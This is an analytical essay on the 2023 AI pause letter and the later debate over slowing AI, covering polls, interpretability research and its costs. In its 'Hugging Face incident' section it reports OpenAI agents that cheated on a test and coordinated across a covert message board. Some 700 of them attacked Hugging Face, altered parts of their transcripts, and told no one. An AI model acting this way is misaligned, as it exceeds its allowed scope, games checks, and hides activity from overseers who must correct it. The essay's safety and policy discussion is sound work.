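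Sam Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could therefore have observed the pause for a while without changing its plans, while its competitors kept training up to GPT-4's level. The institute argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. It was probably right, since Google and Anthropic did not match GPT-4 until about early 2024.

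### Who signed, and why

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk did not help draft it, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. However, Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk had incorporated xAI the same month the letter was published.

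The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and John Hopfield and Daron Acemoglu, who each won a Nobel Prize the following year. The Anh Han, who studies AI races and whose models appear above, also signed. A few names were false, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute, which said people had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, then started checking signatures.

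Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the people who could have started the pause, did not sign, though three DeepMind researchers did. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but neither company had a model close to GPT-4.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked some early signatories what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), they sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, and the others could fill in a short form.

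Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to take notice. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory had not read the whole letter. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cautious companies "some cover". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments, and said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference.

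They worried mostly about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. Some feared extinction, including James Koppel, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. No one in the study thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be.

Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and biased. It cannot show what all 30,000 signatories believed, but it does show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean endorsing its text. Tegmark's account supports this. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow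 down. This weakens the letter as evidence that experts supported a pause. It may also explain why the terms were so loose, since people who do not expect a pause have little reason to work out how to verify one.

### Present harms and speculative ones

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the risks of large language models. On 31 March the four criticised the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the software can do and draws attention away from the companies that exploit workers and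 concentrate power. The statement calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Tegmark replied that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. That is a fair defence of the footnote, but it does not address the researchers' main complaint. A pause on training new models would not have helped people already harmed by existing ones.

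Their description of powerful AI as imaginary has held up less well, given the swarm attack of 2026. The attack involved Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the letter.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks, but thought the letter had chosen the wrong version of each:

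- The letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor thought producing propaganda was the easy part and spreading it the hard part. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.
- The letter asked whether to automate away all jobs. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies instead, as when companies trained image generators on artists' work without paying them.
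- The letter warned of losing control of civilisation. They pointed to security flaws in existing chatbots, and warned that attackers could hijack AI assistants to reveal personal data or shut down systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a pause was the wrong tool. Language models were much cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the knowledge was widespread, and a model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They expected new abilities and risks to come mainly from connecting models to other software. They preferred regulation of each use under product safety and consumer protection law.

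The laptop example does not undermine the institute's proposal, because training a model more powerful than GPT-4 took a huge cluster of chips that few companies had. The point about connecting models to other software is much stronger. A limit on training does not cover what companies do with a model afterwards, and much of the later danger came from letting models act on their own. But the agents of 2026 were also far more capable than GPT-4, so regulating only applications would have missed part of the problem.

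### Too little time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay first published in TIME, he called the six-month moratorium better than nothing and said he respected those who had signed, but he thought they were asking for "too little to solve" the problem. He worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people, not just able to compete with them as the letter described, and he feared that alignment might take decades to solve.

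He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs. Near the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he says that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from such runs. That position makes sense only if you are close to certain, as he was, that continuing would kill everyone. Someone who put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent could support a long pause and still think it mad to risk nuclear war to enforce it.

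His criticism of the six-month pause does not depend on that certainty. If alignment takes decades, the companies would end a short pause in the same position as they began it. The letter's demand for safety beyond a reasonable doubt, read literally, would also have required something close to the indefinite stop he wanted.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Gebru, Narayanan and others claimed that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They published the results as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

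Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

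As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

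One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could rate every harm highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Narayanan and Kapoor complained mainly that fears of catastrophe "diverted resources". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, likewise said the letter distracted from needed "regulation and enforcement" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and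 several other technologists call for a pause*). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the evidence about individuals but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

Later government action offers a little evidence on that question. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as very large training runs. Concern about catastrophe did not keep the other subjects out of the order, though nobody can know whether they would have received more attention otherwise.

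### What happened next

No major laboratory announced a pause. A year later Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that AI companies had, "if anything", sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure to train larger systems. By then Musk had started his own AI company, xAI.

Politicians, however, were suddenly interested. Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content and let outsiders test their models before release. Both promises resembled recommendations in the letter, but were voluntary and did not slow anyone down. The Senate forum, Biden's order and the Bletchley summit followed in the autumn.

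In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI. The group holds protests and lobbies for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely. Tying the pause to this condition avoids the difficulty of choosing a number of months.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman, Hassabis, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 other people signed it. The heads of the leading laboratories could agree to it more easily than to the March letter because it didn't ask them to stop doing anything. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*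 (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded that, historically, the greatest risks have come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself.

Tegmark credits the letter with much of this. "You started getting hearings in the Senate," he told Albergotti. But the hearings may well have had the same cause as the letter. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and GPT-4 had just shown how quickly the technology was improving. Senators had good reason to summon Altman without prompting from Tegmark. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter. The people who give the letter the most credit also organised it, and no one can test what would have happened without it.

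One small effect is easier to trace. The institute says that UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, used the letter within days to urge countries to apply its AI ethics principles faster.

The letter may still have slowed some companies, even though no pause followed. Reiner thought it had made them a little more careful, but admitted that it was impossible to know. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and noted that no new laws had passed.

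### What polls find

Most Americans want AI to slow down. The polling firm Verasight asked about a temporary pause, which is close to the letter's proposal, in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Pew Research Center asked about the pace of development in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *The Economist* and YouGov asked a similar question (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), as did the AP-NORC research center (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, lists two more polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

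| Poll and date | Sample | Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, August 2023 | US voters | Preferred speed of AI development | 72% prefer slowing down | Public Citizen |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure | Verasight |
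| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI's advance | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | US adults | Whether AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree | Public Citizen |
| *The Economist* and YouGov, May 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |

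AI researchers were much more divided. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, about 38 per cent chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current rate. The survey predates the 2026 attack by AI agents, so their views may have changed since.

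Pew and AP-NORC found nearly the same share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, but their other results differ. Pew offered "not sure" as an option, and 16 per cent chose it. In AP-NORC's poll, nearly everyone chose one of the three speeds, and a larger share than in Pew's said the pace was about right or too slow. Some of those people probably had no firm opinion.

Verasight's question made it easy to support the pause. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed it and that stronger regulations would follow, but mentioned no drawbacks. Someone who only wanted regulation could have answered in favour.

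CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The institute's 2023 finding that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development is therefore poor evidence of support for a moratorium.

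Polls that mention foreign competitors can make the same public seem either cautious or impatient about AI, depending on the question. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach that managed the risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara, 2025). A month earlier, TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, polled 1,978 registered voters, and 69 per cent said they were concerned about other countries moving faster on AI and threatening America's long-term security (*National Tracking Poll*, TechNet, 2025).

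A voter could sincerely give both answers, since someone can worry about China without wanting to go faster. AP-NORC's poll is more helpful because the same people rated how important several goals were for the government. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

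## What a pause or slowdown could gain

The case for slowing AI development depends on what people would do with the extra time, because a slower pace does not make AI safer by itself. If companies built the same systems two years later and understood them no better, the delay would only postpone the same accidents.

For years, few of the people who feared AI argued for slowing it down. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, objected to this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three months before the pause letter. She wrote that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI. Many planned instead to build a safe superhuman machine before somebody else built a dangerous one. Grace thought they should also consider not building the dangerous machine, at least while nobody knew how dangerous it was.

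Grace also saw a double standard in how researchers met huge technical problems with enthusiasm but took the difficulty of persuading companies and governments as a reason not to try. She doubted that persuasion was so much harder than designing safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing it before anyone built an unsafe one. Her precedents included nuclear power and human cloning, which societies had slowed or stopped. They are imperfect, since nobody expected cloning to decide which country led the world economy. But she was right that many people had given up on persuasion without comparing the difficulty of the two tasks.

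### Four uses for the time

A delay could let safety research catch up with AI capabilities. This works only if alignment is solvable, safety researchers are short of time more than ideas, and they keep working while capability progress slows. Otherwise, the delay mostly postpones the danger.

Institutions could also use the time to adapt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that politics moves much more slowly than AI. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. The European Union took about three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. A legislature that slow will keep writing rules for models that are no longer in use.

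Governments would have to use the extra time, and their record is mixed. The US Senate held its AI forum in September 2023, and in November 2026 Amodei was still suggesting "an early outline" of a federal law. Lawmakers seem to respond more to warnings than to extra time, so a pause of a few months right after an accident may be more useful than a year-long pause before one.

A third argument is that a pause gives developers time to find mistakes that nobody could undo. Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and a year of study would find such a flaw half the time. Waiting a year then cuts the risk to 5 per cent, provided the developers act on what they find. If they learn nothing, the risk is still 10 per cent and the delay only postpones it. The argument applies much more to losing control of AI than to a faulty chatbot, which a company can quickly withdraw.

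People may also want a say in how such a powerful technology changes their lives, even if it works perfectly. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" and that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum discussion of an open letter, includes a poll in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

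Delay could give the public time to deliberate, but this benefit depends on a government, or some other body answerable to the public, acting on what people decide. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. If the companies choose the pace, they can ignore the result of any public debate. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has also argued that a pause by one laboratory would change which company was in front but would not create the "wider deliberative process that is currently missing".

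### "What would you do with the extra time?"

In 2023, Amodei thought nobody had a good answer to what a slowdown could gain. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Amodei writes that slowing down to study how such models might go wrong felt like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

The comparison is fair for the failures that worry him most. Nobody could have studied a rogue swarm of AI agents in 2023, because no model could have formed one. The comparison is much less persuasive for other uses of a pause, since a legislature doesn't need a capable model to write a reporting law. His reasoning also implies that the best time to slow down would be just before models become dangerous, when they most resemble the dangerous ones, but nobody knows when that is.

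In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called technical progress inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that AI development also needed to slow down.

The first was AI's growing role in AI research. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei distinguishes degrees of recursive self-improvement. For years, companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human involvement or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

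A pause could help safety researchers because their studies take time, and companies release more capable models while the studies are under way. A six-month study of GPT-4 begun in March 2023 would have ended with GPT-4 still among the strongest models anyone could buy. Researchers who began studying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 also had GPT-6 Astra to study by November. As AI does more of the research needed to develop new models, a company can add more capability before anyone has finished examining its last one.

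### The Hugging Face incident

The second development was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone, on a very difficult hacking test. About 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work. Roughly 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they were looking for help with the test.

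Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but most carried on. Some refused to take part. Investigators found no agent that alerted anyone at OpenAI.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already got the correct answers by cheating. Their reasoning shows that they kept attacking because they expected the grading program to check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

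OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways, and the training had reinforced this. The test also gave agents no good way to stop. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

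OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and its account contains a good argument for slowing down, because the company already had many of the precautions that failed. It monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In similar tests it ran later, the safeguards used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One internal team had seen agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not know how significant this was.

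With more time, OpenAI might have followed up the signs in May and extended its monitoring before the tests. Opponents of a slowdown can reply that OpenAI needed better procedures, which it could have adopted without slowing down. Both arguments are plausible, and OpenAI does not say whether haste was to blame. Either way, after the attack there were obvious ways to use extra time, some as simple as switching on a monitor, which answers Amodei's question from 2023.

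The investigation afterwards was also short of time. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and Axios reports that these sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The investigators could not question the model that had led the attack because OpenAI had quarantined it. This was sensible for security but left them with little beyond the agents' own record of events.

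### When delay makes AI safer

Delay helps only if safety research is further along when AI reaches a given level of capability than it would have been otherwise. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in 12 months at full speed, and a slowdown stretches this to 24. Safety researchers working at their usual pace would get twice as much done in that time, but if the slowdown also halved their pace, they would get no more done than in the original 12 months.

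Let *T* be the time until AI reaches the dangerous level at full speed, and *r* the rate of safety work. A slowdown that changes these to *T*′ and *r*′ helps when *r*′*T*′ is greater than *rT*. Safety work can slow down too, as long as it slows proportionally less than capability progress does.

A slowdown could speed up safety work. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a temporary pause by one company. The company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals did not pause too. Safety research would probably progress faster during the pause than it would have otherwise, because more people would be working on alignment. It could also progress more slowly, since safety researchers increasingly use AI models in their work and would have to do without better ones.

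OpenAI tried something similar on a small scale in August 2026, when it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used those weeks to isolate test environments more strictly, attack them to look for weaknesses and extend monitoring to all training and testing that let its stronger models use tools. Staff who receive a top-level alert are now expected to halt the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

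These are real improvements, and they took weeks. But they were mostly known precautions that OpenAI was catching up on, and none solved an open problem in alignment. OpenAI also judged its own progress.

### What safety research has delivered

Some of the most promising work is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, published by Anthropic in May 2026, that translates activations into ordinary language.

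The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the original's information. When Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. These cases matter because good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model has recognised the test.

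A description can help rebuild an activation and still mislead a human reader, since the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

Researchers have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical problems (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Henry quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning, as in the Hugging Face attack.

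Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had hoped to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but it now concentrates more on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that turn activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but the team does not think these tools are reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence.

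If better monitors are enough, that horizon of 6 to 18 months fits Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a year or two looks much too short if safety requires fully understanding what goes on inside a model, because two leading teams have just judged that such an understanding is not close.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more hopeful. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) that the field misread its main evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, time spent on interpretability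 would achieve more than the two teams expect, though researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still be far from able to predict what a thousand agents will do together.

Work on preventing deliberate misuse of AI has sometimes moved faster than planned. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an automated method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match what hundreds of outside testers could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, nearly three months early. But blocking dangerous requests from people is a narrower problem than making a capable agent reliable when it acts on its own.

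### Whether the work needs ever newer models

Safety research depends partly on new generations of models. Nobody would have known to train agents against joining a swarm before agents could form one, and better models can search through more evidence. If researchers could learn about safety only from new models, a pause would stop their work along with everyone else's.

But much useful safety research does not need the newest model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on three models, the oldest being Claude Haiku 3.5, from 2024. Cammarata found his clue in an image model from 2014. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers will have enough to study for a year or two without a new one. To study the behaviour behind the July attack, they need models recent enough to show it, and the 2026 models do. A pause in 2026 would therefore set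 safety research back much less than a pause in 2023 would have.

New models can also make working safety methods less effective. Developers can catch a good deal of bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI spent part of the summer extending its monitoring of written reasoning, then found that the reasoning of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

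People usually describe safety research as lagging behind capabilities but advancing at its own pace. If each new generation of models also undoes part of the safety work on the last, the case for delay is stronger, because developing new models more slowly would protect what researchers have already achieved.

### Slowing down while building

The length of delay needed depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Amodei asks for the shortest. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take adequate time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It does not mean halting training. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, describes pacing similarly in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), as giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of imposing a fixed delay.

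Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a stronger new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If companies kept to 14 days throughout, Lifland expects the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued.

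These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Amodei also proposes other measures. But the waiting period alone falls well short of the extra year or two that he says would make a great difference.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the approach inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had originally compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after seeing the 14-day offer.

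Häggström's analogy of driving through fog near an unseen edge suits anyone who thinks no current research shows where AI becomes dangerous. Amodei would presumably reply that tools like Anthropic's already give developers a partial view of what lies ahead. A pause would not by itself show where the danger begins, so Häggström depends on safety research as much as Amodei does, but a pause would give that research more time.

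### Stopping at a danger threshold

A company can also agree in advance to stop when its models reach a stated level of danger, or when its precautions fall behind. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it delayed its Astra model after early evidence that the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier laboratory had slowed one of its models because of hacking risks.

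A threshold imposes no restrictions until a model reaches it, so people who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on one. But it depends on good measurement, and a model that recognises tests may look safer than it is. Thresholds that apply only on release would also have missed the July attack, because the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to sell.

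Companies can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios, it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for a slower pace. He now says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the company to judge when the evidence is strong enough to stop.

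### Stopping until somebody shows it is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for a complete stop in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training will give a system goals nobody intended. A superintelligence with such goals, they say, would take the resources people need to live. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods and anything like the present understanding of AI, every human will die.

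Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody gets a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no one to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems cannot establish how a system will behave once it could win a fight with humanity. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

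The July attack fits the first part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument well, since training had rewarded cheating and the agents then cheated on a scale nobody had planned. But there is also some reason to doubt the pair's certainty, because some agents refused to join in and ordinary safeguards greatly reduced the behaviour in later tests. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these agents were far too weak for their restraint to prove anything about a superintelligence.

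The dispute with Amodei is about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. He compares the pessimists' view to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" and says that careful choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Experiments on present models can narrow this disagreement only a little, because it is about models that do not exist.

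The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". People can support the ban without accepting that doom is certain. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories within weeks, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right.

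The statement is narrower than the 2023 letter because companies could keep building AI below superintelligence, but it also asks for much more because it has no time limit. Even a scientific consensus on safety would not be enough if the public still objected. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether buy-in means a poll, a legislative vote or a referendum. Somebody would also have to decide which systems count as steps towards superintelligence. Because AI already does part of the research, a company could build such a system unintentionally.

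## What a pause or slowdown could cost

People who want to slow AI down mostly accept that doing so would have downsides. In September 2026, Altman wrote that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs", but he called pacing "well worth this cost" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). A slowdown would delay any benefits of advanced AI. If it went badly, it could also make AI more dangerous, by letting less careful developers take the lead or by leading to a sudden jump in capability later.

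### Lives lost while waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates that about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 62 million a year. As a simple illustration, if advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, and only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths and extinction would result in 8.2 billion. Because 62 million is about 0.75 per cent of 8.2 billion, the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.25 per cent.

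The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| The delay lasts two years | 1.5 points |
| AI prevents only one death in ten | 0.08 points |
| Each death prevented adds 10 years of life, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| Extinction also prevents the lives of 82 billion future people | 0.07 points |

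Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 0.5 per cent can't justify a year's delay on the original assumptions, because even removing all of that risk would not be enough. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay has to remove about a thirteenth of it. If developers learn nothing during the delay, it won't achieve even the smallest reduction in the table.

A pause that postpones a drug's discovery by a year also postpones its arrival by a year, even if the drug needs ten years of trials. But during a pause on training stronger models, people could still use the present ones to look for drugs. Amodei told a conference in September 2026 that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if it froze where it was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). That is a guess by someone who sells the technology.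 If it is even roughly right, though, a short pause would leave a lot of useful work to do, and the loss from waiting would be well below the figure in the first row.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

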